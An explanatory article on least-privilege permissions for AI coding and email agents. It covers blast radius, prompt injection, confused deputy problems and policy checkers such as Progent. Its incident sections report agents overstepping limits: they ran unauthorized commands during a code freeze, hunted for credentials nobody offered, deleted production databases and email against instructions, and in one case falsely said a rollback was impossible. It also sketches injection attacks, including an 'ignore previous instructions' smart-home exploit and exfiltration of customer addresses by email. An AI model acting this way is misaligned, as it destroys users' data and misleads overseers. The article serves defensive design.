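# Least-privilege permissions for AI agents: how limits on access contain damage and change the problem an agent solves

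## What an AI agent is and what a permission does

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses the next one, until the task ends. A chatbot gives its user text, and the user decides what to do with it. An agent edits files, runs programs and sends requests itself, so its errors can directly affect files and systems. Two well-documented examples are the coding tools Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI.

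A permission is a rule that lets an agent perform a certain kind of action on a particular resource, such as reading one folder or querying one database. Computer scientists developed much of the theory behind these rules in the 1960s and 1970s, when many people began to share one computer. Their best-known advice, the principle of least privilege, is that a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs.

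A developer at an online shop might ask an agent to make a failing test suite pass in the shop's code repository. The tests are small programs that run parts of the shop's code and check the results, such as whether a discount is calculated correctly. From the developer's laptop, the agent could also reach the test files, the customer database, the internet and a deployment key, a credential for putting new code on the live site. The agent has to change some of the shop's code, but it is much less clear whether it needs to change or use any of these other resources.

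### The agent loop

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, carries out the actions and applies the permission rules. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle as OpenAI built it. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a command. The harness runs any tool call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user with no further tool call.

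Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example close to the shop's task. The user asks the agent to fix one file's failing tests. The model first requests the test command, which shows three failures. It then reads the code file and the test file. On the third turn it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its last message contains only text, which ends the loop. A bigger job can chain dozens of tool calls, each chosen based on earlier results.

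At each of those steps, the harness applies permissions after the request and before the action. Claude Code checks each requested call in a fixed order, starting with any custom checks the operator has attached. Its permission rules are of three kinds: a deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule holds it until the user confirms, and an allow rule lets it run. The harness checks the rules in that order and applies the first one that matches, so a broad allow rule cannot override a narrow deny rule.

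The loop continues after a call is blocked. The harness sends the model a rejection message in place of the output, and the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed, according to Anthropic. So a rejection stops one action and gives the model new information, which it may use well or badly.

### Permission and authority

An AI agent may be able to do far more than its list of permissions shows. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which covers what a program may do directly to the things it can access, from authority, which also covers the effects it can cause through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a system's password file and Bob may not, but Alice is also allowed to talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file without having permission to. In a mailing-list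 discussion, Karp (2026) gives the example of a user who has permission to call a service. If the service updates a database in response, the user has the authority to make that update.

The online shop could easily have this problem. Suppose the agent may edit files in the repository but cannot read the deployment key. A build server holds the key and publishes whatever the repository contains every night. The agent then has authority over the live site, though none of its permissions refer to the site. If the shop changes the build server to publish only versions a person has signed off, the agent's authority shrinks while its permissions stay the same.

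This makes authority harder to measure, because it depends on how every program along the way behaves, which nobody can predict in general. Miller and Shapiro therefore work with bounds. An analyst can ignore behaviour, look only at who may access what, and mark everything that some permitted path connects to the agent. If no path leads to the customer database, the agent reliably has no authority over it. If a path exists, the agent might have authority, and the analyst has to study the programs on that path to narrow down the answer. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms and of several such bounds.

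### Stated and enforced limits

The developer can keep the agent away from the customer database with a stated limit or an enforced one. The stated limit here would be an instruction such as "do not touch the customer database", which works only if the model reads it correctly and follows it. The enforced limit would be to run the agent with no database password and no network route to the database, which works whatever the model tries to do. Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the harness allows. A limit is enforced if the action would still fail when the model ignored its instructions.

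Training a model to respect a limit does not enforce that limit. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model trained never to do something will refrain with some probability, which depends on the input and the context. The paper compares this with a processor that marks a region of memory as non-executable and then refuses to run code from it every time. If a guard is right 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the 1% of cases where it fails.

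Enforcement has gaps because software can block only the actions that pass through it. According to a University of Vermont guide, Claude Code applies its permission rules inside its own process before a tool runs, while the operating system's kernel applies the built-in sandbox to shell commands and every process they start. A sandbox limits what the programs in it can touch. The kernel enforces those limits whatever a command attempts, but they do not apply to Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files. Similarly, Codex's sandbox covers its included shell tool, but tools from outside servers have to supply their own guardrails, as Bolin notes.

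Permission systems also differ in what happens when an agent reaches the limit of its access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates what commands can technically do from when the agent must stop and ask. By default, Codex on a developer's machine can write only inside the current workspace and has no network access, and it asks for approval to exceed these limits. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe the boundary as the part that holds "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing". The request for approval is called an approval gate, and its value depends on the judgement of whoever answers.

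In practice, the prompt often describes enforced limits to the model. Codex inserts a message that describes the sandbox, lists the writable folders and explains when to ask for permission. In Claude Code, if the user denies a whole tool, the harness removes it from the model's view. If the user denies only certain commands, the tool stays visible and the harness blocks matching calls. Both rules prevent the forbidden action, but they give the model different information while it is planning, which could well affect the plan it picks.

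### Least privilege, and what an agent inherits

The classic statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of its eight design principles for secure systems is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer had published a version a year earlier that covered every program but only "privileged" users; Seamons (2017) reproduces it in course slides.

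Saltzer and Schroeder favored least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that it reduces the number of privileged programs, which means fewer unintended interactions between them and fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They offered all eight of their design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs careful review but may turn out to be fine.

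Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether "least privilege" means least permission or least authority, and they think the difference is enormous. An agent that can edit only the shop's repository looks tightly restricted if we consider its permissions, but much less so if we consider its authority, which includes what it can cause through the build server.

Ordinary operating systems make either version hard to follow because they mostly grant permissions to user accounts rather than to individual programs. Any program the user starts can then do everything the account can do. Miller and Shapiro's example is the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. It can also read all of the user's email, even when the system works as its designers specified.

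They trace the cause to the way users pass files to programs, and compare two Unix commands that can copy a file. The command "cp" receives two file names as plain text and opens the files itself. Since the user might type any name, "cp" has to be able to open any file the user can open. With "cat", the user can have the command shell open the two files first and pass "cat" only those open files. On today's systems "cat" still runs with all the user's authority, but it doesn't need that authority to copy the file.

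An agent is in the same position as "cp", but to a greater degree, because it receives a sentence such as "make the tests pass", with no file names, and has to work out which files, programs and credentials the task needs. When the shop's developer starts it from an ordinary account with no further restrictions, it can edit whatever the developer can edit and use any password or key that the account can read. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its maker can declare its permissions in advance, but Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent's needs become known only once the user sets the task. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, argue that the 1975 principles should govern agents anyway. Their proposed design creates a temporary agent for each task, gives it only the data the task requires, and discards it afterwards.

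### Four reasons an agent may act harmfully

How much permissions matter depends on what could go wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a separate model approves or blocks actions instead of the user, and groups the causes of dangerous actions into four categories.

An overeager action serves the user's task but goes beyond what the user authorized. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking. The log also includes an attempt to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database. Overeager actions are hard to catch because the agent's reasoning contains nothing hostile and looks like ordinary problem-solving. They also don't necessarily become rarer as models improve. Anthropic's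 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 found the model well aligned overall, but with some increase in overly agentic behaviour when it operated a computer. At the shop, an overeager agent might see that a test cannot connect to its database, find the password for the customer database, and use that instead.

In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. It thinks a shared resource is a test copy, or that someone else's branch of the code is its own. The shop's agent might wipe the customer database, thinking it was deleting test data.

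Prompt injection is text that someone places in material the agent reads, to redirect the agent from the user's task. The shop's agent might look up an error message online and find a page containing instructions to send its credentials to a certain address. Such text is hard to filter because agents also have good reasons to follow instructions in what they read, such as those in a tool's documentation.

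The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in its account of auto mode that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable general-access model, as "very low".

A stated limit will not work equally well against all four causes. A clear instruction may be enough to hold back an overeager agent, because it is trying to help. It is less useful against an honest mistake, because an agent that believes it is clearing test data also believes it is obeying. Injected text may override the instruction, and a misaligned model may disregard it. An enforced limit provides the same defence whatever the cause, as Anthropic says of blocking in general. If the shop's agent cannot obtain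 the deployment key, it cannot misuse the key for any of the four reasons.

### Two claims about permissions

Suppose the shop now lets the agent edit the application code, read and run the tests, and do nothing else. The shop might hope for either of two benefits.

One effect of permissions is to limit damage. The agent may still write bad code, but it cannot wipe the customer database or post the deployment key on the internet. Security engineers call the worst damage that remains possible the blast radius. As the build server example shows, they have to work it out from the agent's authority, not just its permission list.

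Permissions also change the problem the agent is in effect solving. If the agent can edit the test files, it has at least two ways to make the suite pass: repair the code, or weaken the tests until the broken code satisfies them. Making the test files read-only rules out the second. Likewise, an agent that can reach the customer database has to infer whether the developer would mind if it used the database, and removing that access removes the need to guess. In both examples, the permissions change while the request and the model stay the same. A narrow permission might also give the agent the new and unwelcome problem of how to get around the restriction.

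An engineer can check the claim that limits on access contain damage by tracing what the agent can reach. The claim that they also change the problem an agent solves is about behaviour, so testing it requires running the same agent under different permissions.

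## How much damage a set of permissions allows

To estimate the blast radius of the online shop's agent, an engineer would list every outcome the agent could cause through any sequence of actions, quantify the damage from each, and take the largest figure. The result doesn't depend on how likely the outcome is or why the agent might cause it.

### Blast radius and expected loss

Let R be the set of states the agent can reach, and L(s) the loss in state s. The blast radius is the maximum of L(s) over R. The expected loss is the sum over R of L(s) times the probability of s. Permissions determine R, while the probabilities depend on the model, the task and the text the agent reads.

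Suppose losing the customer database would cost the shop $500,000, and the agent destroys it on one task in 1,000. The expected loss is $500 per task. If the shop switches to a better model that makes the same error on one task in 10,000, the expected loss falls to $50. The blast radius is still $500,000, because the new model has the same database password.

This matters more as the shop uses the agent more. Over 2,000 independent tasks, the first model has about an 86% chance of destroying the database at least once, and the better model about 18%. But a shop that trusts the better model may well give it ten times as much work, and over 20,000 tasks that model's chance also rises to about 86%.

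Taking away the password makes the outcome impossible, and the blast radius drops to the cost of the next-worst thing the agent can do, perhaps publishing broken code on the live site. If the shop first cuts off the agent's internet access and leaves the password, the expected loss may fall, but the blast radius stays at $500,000.

But engineers estimate R from the paths they know about, and a more capable model might find one they missed, for instance through a flaw in the build server. In that case the blast radius was always larger than the estimate, and the model only exposed the error.

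Neither number is enough to decide which permissions to grant. A shop that looked only at the worst case would refuse access that is very useful and almost never goes wrong, so it also has to consider how likely the damage is. But nobody has good estimates of that for rare disasters, and an attacker can use prompt injection to steer the agent towards the worst outcome. The blast radius is useful because the shop can limit it without knowing how likely a disaster is or whether someone will try to cause one.

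The shop can also reduce L(s) without changing what the agent can reach. With a nightly copy of the database stored where the agent has no access, the shop would lose a day of orders and spend some hours on repair if the agent wiped the database. A copy that the agent can delete along with the original does not reduce the worst case.

### Replit: one database for testing and for live data

We can check these ideas against the losses in three well-known accidents. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, which also hosts the apps its agent makes. After nine days the agent deleted the app's production database, which held the live data. By SaaStr's count, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

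Permission to write directly to live data during development made this possible. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit at that time used the same database for preview, testing and production. Lemkin's team had assumed the databases were separate.

Lemkin had also set a stated limit, a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr mentions eleven separate warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that when he questioned the agent afterwards, it admitted to running unauthorized commands and said it had panicked at empty query results. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. More importantly, SaaStr found a true code freeze impossible to enforce on Replit, so Lemkin could only repeat the instruction.

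The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. This was false, and he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, according to TechTarget. The accident still took up around 100 hours of working time, according to heise online.

A narrower permission would have confined the agent to a separate development database. Replit started rolling out this separation after the accident, and SaaStr believes it would have prevented the deletion. That seems right, since the agent could then have wiped only test records. The separation would not have enforced the code freeze, however, and SaaStr doubted that Replit's new planning-only mode would do so either.

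### PocketOS: a token for domain names that could delete a database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane describes the task as routine work in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes.

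The agent came across a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It had no credential for this, so it searched for one and found an API token (a key that lets software send commands to a service) in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He didn't know that it also gave access to every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes. The agent deleted the volume with a single request, and Railway asked for no confirmation.

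The project's rules told the agent never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover the deletion, though its purpose clearly did. The agent later wrote that the deletion violated the rule, and that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If it did guess this, its action was both overeager and an honest mistake, because it went looking for a credential nobody had offered it and then misjudged what it was deleting.

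Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume, so they disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Then he reached Railway's chief executive, who had the data restored within 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway also had separate offsite backups for disasters such as a data center failure.

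PocketOS could not have counted on this. *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, concerns another customer whose volume disappeared eleven days earlier. A Railway employee replies there that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window covers only deletions made in the dashboard. A customer who read that reply would have had to treat a volume deleted through the API as gone, and include its full value when estimating the blast radius.

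The two companies disagree about whether a narrower permission was available. Crane writes that users could not limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, which made every token effectively all-powerful. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including a project token that the user can restrict to one environment. He concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

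Both could be partly right. A token restricted to staging would have protected the production database. But if Crane needed the token to manage his live service's domains, it had to work in production, and a production-only token would have helped only if it also excluded deletion. A permission for domain changes alone fits the job best. Crane could also have prevented this accident by running the agent where it could not read the file that held the token.

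Railway responded the following week by making volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). An agent with the same token could still delete every volume in the account, but the owner would have two days to notice and undo it. The recovery period does not help with data that an agent overwrites or leaks.

### OpenClaw: an instruction that disappeared

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers to handle email, calendars and similar chores. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked hers to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, but it began deleting her mail without her approval.

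In posts reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Yue attributes this to compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. A screenshot shows the agent running commands to move everything older than a certain date to the trash while she writes "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over three minutes. The messages had no effect, and she had to run to the computer that hosted the agent and kill its processes.

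So the stated limit failed differently from Lemkin's, because the original instruction was probably no longer in the model's context when it started deleting. Yue was not certain of the full explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told a reader that she had earlier removed the instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's configuration files, but thought she might have missed one.

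How much she lost is less clear. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* entry records an attempt to delete them. The commands in the screenshot put messages in the trash, where a user can normally retrieve them, but none of these accounts mentions whether she retrieved them.

The task needed only permission to read, since Yue had asked for suggestions. The agent reached her mail through a command-line tool for Google services. According to the instructions for *gogcli* (2026), the tool requests full access to a Gmail account by default but has a read-only option that makes any attempted change fail. Yue's configuration is not public. Google's permission levels for Gmail include one for viewing messages and another that also allows changes but cannot bypass the trash. Full access adds immediate, permanent deletion, and Google advises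 developers to request it only if their application needs that. With read-only access, the agent could not have deleted anything, even if it had forgotten every instruction. With the middle level, it could have made the same mistake, but the damage would have been reversible.

Yue had tested the agent on a small "toy" inbox for weeks before connecting her real one. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) repeats her verdict that the switch was a rookie mistake. Her trial gave evidence about the probability of a bad action, but only for inboxes too small to trigger compaction. It gave no evidence about the blast radius, which jumped when she connected the real inbox, however well the agent had behaved until then.

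Running an agent on a separate machine protects the files on the main computer, but it doesn't protect an email account, which the agent can reach from any machine with the right credential. Willison noted that people were buying Mac Minis just for OpenClaw so that it could not destroy their main computer, while still connecting it to their private email and data.

These accidents show that the concept of blast radius can be difficult to apply. Lemkin didn't know that testing and production shared a database, and Crane didn't know what his token could do, so either of them could have read a list of the agent's permissions and still greatly underestimated the blast radius. Yue presumably knew that the agent could delete mail, and relied on an instruction to prevent it. The accidents became famous because they were dramatic, so they can't show how often agents destroy data.

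### Permissions that are dangerous together

To do its damage, Crane's agent had to be able to read files outside its task and send requests over the internet, and the token had to allow deletion. Many developers would grant an agent the first two permissions without much thought. Withholding either one would have prevented the damage, because the agent had to read the file to get the token and needed network access to use it.

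Two sets of permissions held together can let an agent reach states that neither set allows alone. The blast radius of the combined set is at least as large as the larger of the two, and it can exceed their sum. Suppose one shop agent can read customer records but can report only to the developer, and another can send emails but holds no private information. Neither can do any damage by leaking records. A single agent with both permissions could send the whole customer list to a stranger. Reviewers who approve permissions one by one will miss this risk.

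The best-known dangerous combination of permissions is what Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Say the shop's agent answers customer emails, looks up orders in the database, and sends replies. An attacker sends what looks like a complaint but contains an instruction to look up the last hundred customers and send their addresses to the attacker. The model receives the shop's instructions and the attacker's as text in the same prompt, and it has no reliable way to tell which it should obey. If it follows the attacker's, it already has the access it needs to carry them out.

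Removing any one of the parts stops this attack. Without access to customer records, the agent has nothing worth stealing. If only the shop's own staff can write to the agent, the attacker can't give it instructions. If the agent can't send anything out, it may still follow the injected text, but the attacker won't receive the records. Preventing an agent from sending data out is harder than it sounds, because it can often do so in unobvious ways, such as by requesting a web address that contains the data.

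Injected text can also do harm without taking any data. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls a smart home. A guest may leave messages but may not open the front door. The agent, acting for the owner, can do both of the things an attack needs, which are reading messages and opening the door, so a guest can get in by leaving a message that the agent obeys. The researchers tried a version of this attack on a system whose model had been specially trained to resist injection. They combined an owner's request to read guests' messages with an attacker's command to ignore previous instructions and open the door, and found that the attack remained practical.

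Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, limits an agent to at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should approve what the agent does. The reasoning is that nobody can yet detect prompt injection reliably, so designers should assume that it will sometimes succeed and limit the damage it can do.

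The Rule of Two is easy to apply, but it is a defence against attackers and a poor guide to how much an agent can destroy. According to published accounts, the agents at Replit and PocketOS could access sensitive systems and change them, and hostile text played no part in either accident. With only two of the three properties, the agents satisfied the rule, but they still deleted both companies' databases. Yue's agent had all three properties, since anyone can send an email to an inbox, so the rule would have required supervision. She had asked for supervision, but through an instruction to the agent.

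The rule also depends on where one session ends and the next begins. An agent could read a hostile web page in the morning, save a note about it, and open the customer database in a fresh session in the afternoon. Each session has only two of the properties, but if the agent reads the note in the afternoon, the attacker's text reaches the session with the private data.

### Permissions spread over several agents

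The same problem arises when the permissions belong to different agents that can pass data or requests to each other. Ji and colleagues draw two examples from the history of phone apps. In collusion, one app reads the user's email credentials and passes them to a second app, which has internet access and sends them out. In a confused deputy attack, an app without permission to see the phone's location gets it through the system's settings app, which has that permission. Agents make these attacks easier in one respect, because they accept requests in ordinary language, and a message from one agent can redirect another just as a web page can.

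Requiring a person to approve each version took away the coding agent's authority over the live site. Suppose the shop replaces that person with a review agent that bases its decisions on summaries the coding agent writes. The coding agent then regains much of that authority, though neither agent's list of permissions would show it.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) offers a way to search for such arrangements before anyone runs the agents. The method first places every resource in a tree that follows the company's structure. The distance between two resources depends on the smallest branch that contains both. If that branch is at depth D, with the whole company at depth 0, the distance is 2 to the power −(2D + 1). Two resources that have only the company in common are 1/2 apart, and two that share only a top-level division are 1/8 apart. Each further level down divides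 the distance by four. If either resource is sensitive, the distance is then multiplied by a number between 1 and 2.

The next step is to work out which agents can influence which. One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages, as long as the greatest distance between the resources involved reaches a threshold that the company sets. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it is allowed to do, plus everything allowed to the agents it can influence, directly or through other agents. The method flags a pair of agents if one can approve access for the other and either can influence the other. It can also flag influence between parts of the company that are supposed to stay separate.

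Parisel's worked example includes a pair of agents much like the shop's. A requesting agent puts evidence in a queue, and a deciding agent reads it and decides whether to release something to the requester. The company in the example sets the influence threshold at 0.21875 and allows each agent a maximum span of 0.5. Both agents have a span of 0.21875, well below the limit. But the requester can influence the agent that rules on its request, so the method flags the pair.

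The paper proves that, for any three actions, the distance between two of them never exceeds the larger of the other two distances. It also proves that a flag remains when the company lowers the threshold or considers a larger group of agents. These proofs are useful checks on the mathematics, but they don't establish that flagged systems cause more harm than others, and Parisel presents no measurements.

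Parisel calls the distance a "blast radius", an unfortunate name because it describes how far apart an agent's powers lie in the company, not how much loss they could cause. Two actions on the same resource are always at distance zero, so an agent that could only read and delete the customer database would have a blast radius of zero, even though it could cause perhaps $500,000 in damage. Parisel acknowledges that the measure does not account for the severity of an operation and leaves this to future work.

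Like Miller and Shapiro's bounds on authority, the method also errs on the side of caution, because it counts everything an influenced agent may do, whether or not the first agent could make it do so. Its results are only as good as its inputs. Someone at the company has to draw the tree, label the sensitive resources and record which approvals unlock what, and people get such records wrong, as Crane's token shows.

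Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, intervenes while the agents are running. It attaches security labels to each agent, tool and database, and tracks how information moves between them. Before each action, it checks the path so far against a set of rules, then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. At the shop, a rule could block any email that follows a read of the customer database, even if one agent reads the database and another sends the email. Checking each agent separately would miss this combination because each action is permitted on its own.

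In tests on standard collections of attacks and tasks, no attack succeeded against SEAgent, including those that worked through untrusted or confused agents. The protected agents completed about as many tasks as unprotected ones. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that keeps tools apart, completed up to 34% fewer tasks and raised false alarms on up to 20% of tasks that needed several tools. So a system can apparently watch for combinations with little loss in task completion, at least on benchmark tasks with rules and labels that suit them.

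The result depends on Ji and colleagues' strong assumptions that the tools are trustworthy and that agents overstep only when hostile input prompts them to. This excludes overeager actions and honest mistakes, which seem to account for the deletion at PocketOS. A suitable rule might have blocked that deletion too, but the 0% figure is no evidence either way. The deletion does fit their definition of privilege escalation, which is any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires. But they note that this set is often unknown in advance, which makes the definition hard to apply.

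## What "least" means when the agent chooses its own steps

The principle of least privilege depends on knowing what a program needs before it runs. For an ordinary program such as a backup tool, a reviewer can read the code, see which folders the tool copies, and grant access to those folders. A reviewer can't do this for an agent, because it chooses its steps as it works. When the shop's developer asks it to make the tests pass, nobody yet knows whether the fault lies in the discount code, a shared library or an old settings file, and fixing each would require a different permission.

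Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a browser agent and GitLab, a website where programmers manage code and discuss problems with it. A user asks the agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The narrowest policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent now needs to read the whole discussion, and if the issue depends on another one, it might have good reason to read that one too. The system could clear the agent's context and work out a new policy, which is secure but discards useful information. If it keeps the context, it has to revise the permissions while text from untrusted people is already in the prompt.

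So any single grant of permissions at the start is a guess, which can expose things the task never needed or stop the agent halfway. Tu and Tu (2026) conclude in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* that an agent has to meet the least-privilege requirement each time the model chooses a command, argument, target or retry.

There may also be no single "least" set of permissions. Suppose the shop's agent needs a customer's delivery address, which appears in both the order records and the customer's profile. Permission to read either is enough, and neither permission includes the other, so both are minimal. Access to the order records also exposes what people bought, while access to profiles exposes their birthdays and phone numbers. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) looked for such ties in the permission tables that Microsoft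 and Google publish. The minimal set was not unique for about 30–33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services, and for 3.2% of Google tasks. The competing sets always allowed different operations. Ranking them by sensitivity often doesn't help, since Microsoft's scale puts a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (separate operations the service offers) at the same level as one that reaches 11. The paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

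### Where a permission can be narrowed

Suppose the shop's agent now answers customer emails and can look up orders, issue refunds and send replies. The shop can narrow the agent's privileges at several levels.

The coarsest way to limit an agent is to choose which tools it gets. The support agent doesn't need a tool for publishing code, so the harness can leave it out. But a tool the agent needs for only one step stays available at every step, for any purpose.

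The harness can instead decide about each call separately. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for this because a broad credential granted at the start is little evidence that a later action serves the user's request. The agent might, for example, get permission for one refund, which expires after use. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) tested what happens when approvals stay in force and accumulate over a long history. In the four model families where this clearly helped attackers, between 11% and 35% of attacks succeeded when each old approval covered a whole tool. The added risk shrank when an approval covered only one exact resource, and disappeared when approvals could not be reused.

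A permission can also restrict the arguments of a call, which are the details the model fills in. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) contrasts permission to transfer money with permission to transfer $100 to Bob. The shop could similarly limit a refund to $40 on one order, but it has to restrict the right argument. Letting the agent email only the person who wrote in would not stop the fake complaint that asks for a hundred customers' addresses, because that person is the attacker. The shop could stop it by letting the agent look up only that person's orders.

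Even a permitted call may return more data than the task needs. The order lookup could give the agent the delivery status and leave out the address, the card digits and the notes from staff. This limits what the agent can leak, and it may also protect the agent from injected text. If the lookup can return only "packed", "sent" or "delivered", an attacker can't insert an instruction into the result.

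Finally, the agent may pass part of its work to a sub-agent, perhaps to check a parcel on the courier's website. The sub-agent needs the tracking number and access to that site, but not the refund tool. *MasDrift* (2026) describes a defence in which a policy travels with the delegated task. Its rules state how far each tool may reach and whether the agent may use it now, only after approval, or never. Each agent along the way can tighten these rules but not loosen them.

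All of these limits work on tool calls that have a clear meaning. They are much weaker for a tool that runs any shell command, because one command can start a program that does many other things. Limiting what that program does requires enforcement by the operating system.

### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm by using a permission for the wrong person. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. They could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to store statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so it gave the compiler permission to write to files there.

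The company's billing records were also in SYSX. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging information. The compiler had permission to write in SYSX, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy found it hard to say what the compiler should have done differently. It could not refuse all names in SYSX, because that directory did not exist when the programmers wrote this part of the code, and some users might have good reason to put output there. A list of forbidden files would need an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare introduced a way for a program to choose which of its two authorities to use for a request, but some programs soon needed more than two. The underlying problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler held permissions from two sources and could not keep them apart. It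 was supposed to write the statistics with its own authority and the debugging output with the user's, but had no way to specify which authority applied to each.

His solution was to use capabilities, which are references to resources that also carry permission to use them. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output instead of typing a file name. A user who cannot write to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply. The compiler doesn't have to work out whom it is acting for, because each request comes with its own authority. UT Austin lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, show a version for current systems, in which the program that launches the compiler opens the debug file and passes it the open file, just as a command shell can open a file for "cat" to copy.

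AI agents are unusually prone to the confused deputy problem. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as an example of it, in which the agent acts on text from an untrusted source with the user's authority. When the support agent follows the fake complaint and reads a hundred addresses, it uses the shop's permission for a stranger's benefit. With capabilities, the harness could identify the customer from the email account before the agent starts, and give it a reference to only that customer's orders. The agent would then be unable to request anyone else's, and wouldn't need to judge whether the writer was entitled to them.

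Capabilities protect an agent less completely than they protect a compiler. The compiler's code always uses the user's capability for the debugging output, but a model that holds references to two customers' orders chooses between them based on the text in its prompt, some of which an attacker may have written. Starting a separate session for each customer seems safer than trusting the model to keep their orders apart. Someone also has to decide which references to give the agent, because a request such as "make the tests pass" doesn't include any.

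### Progent: rules that change during the task

Progent is a system that writes the rules for each task and revises them as the agent learns more. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker applies a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments. In Progent's notation, a rule for the shop could be:

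`allow issue_refund when { order = 4127 and amount ≤ 40 }, fallback return "Only order 4127, up to $40."`

When the agent requests a call, the checker collects the rules for that tool. It tries the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and applies the first one whose conditions match. If none matches, it blocks the call. After a block, the checker can end the run, ask the user, or return a message to the agent, depending on the fallback. By default it returns a message that explains the reason and suggests trying other tools or arguments. The check doesn't use a language model, so injected text cannot cause it to make an exception.

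A language model does write the rules, however. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a certain email. The first policy, based only on this request, allows a search for an email with that sender and subject. The task in the email is to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy model therefore proposes adding tools for reading email, looking up the account and posting to Slack. Once the agent has found the account name, "alice", the policy model restricts Slack messages to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If the agent obeys and requests the tool for sending email, the checker blocks the call because no rule allows it, but the agent can still post the summary.

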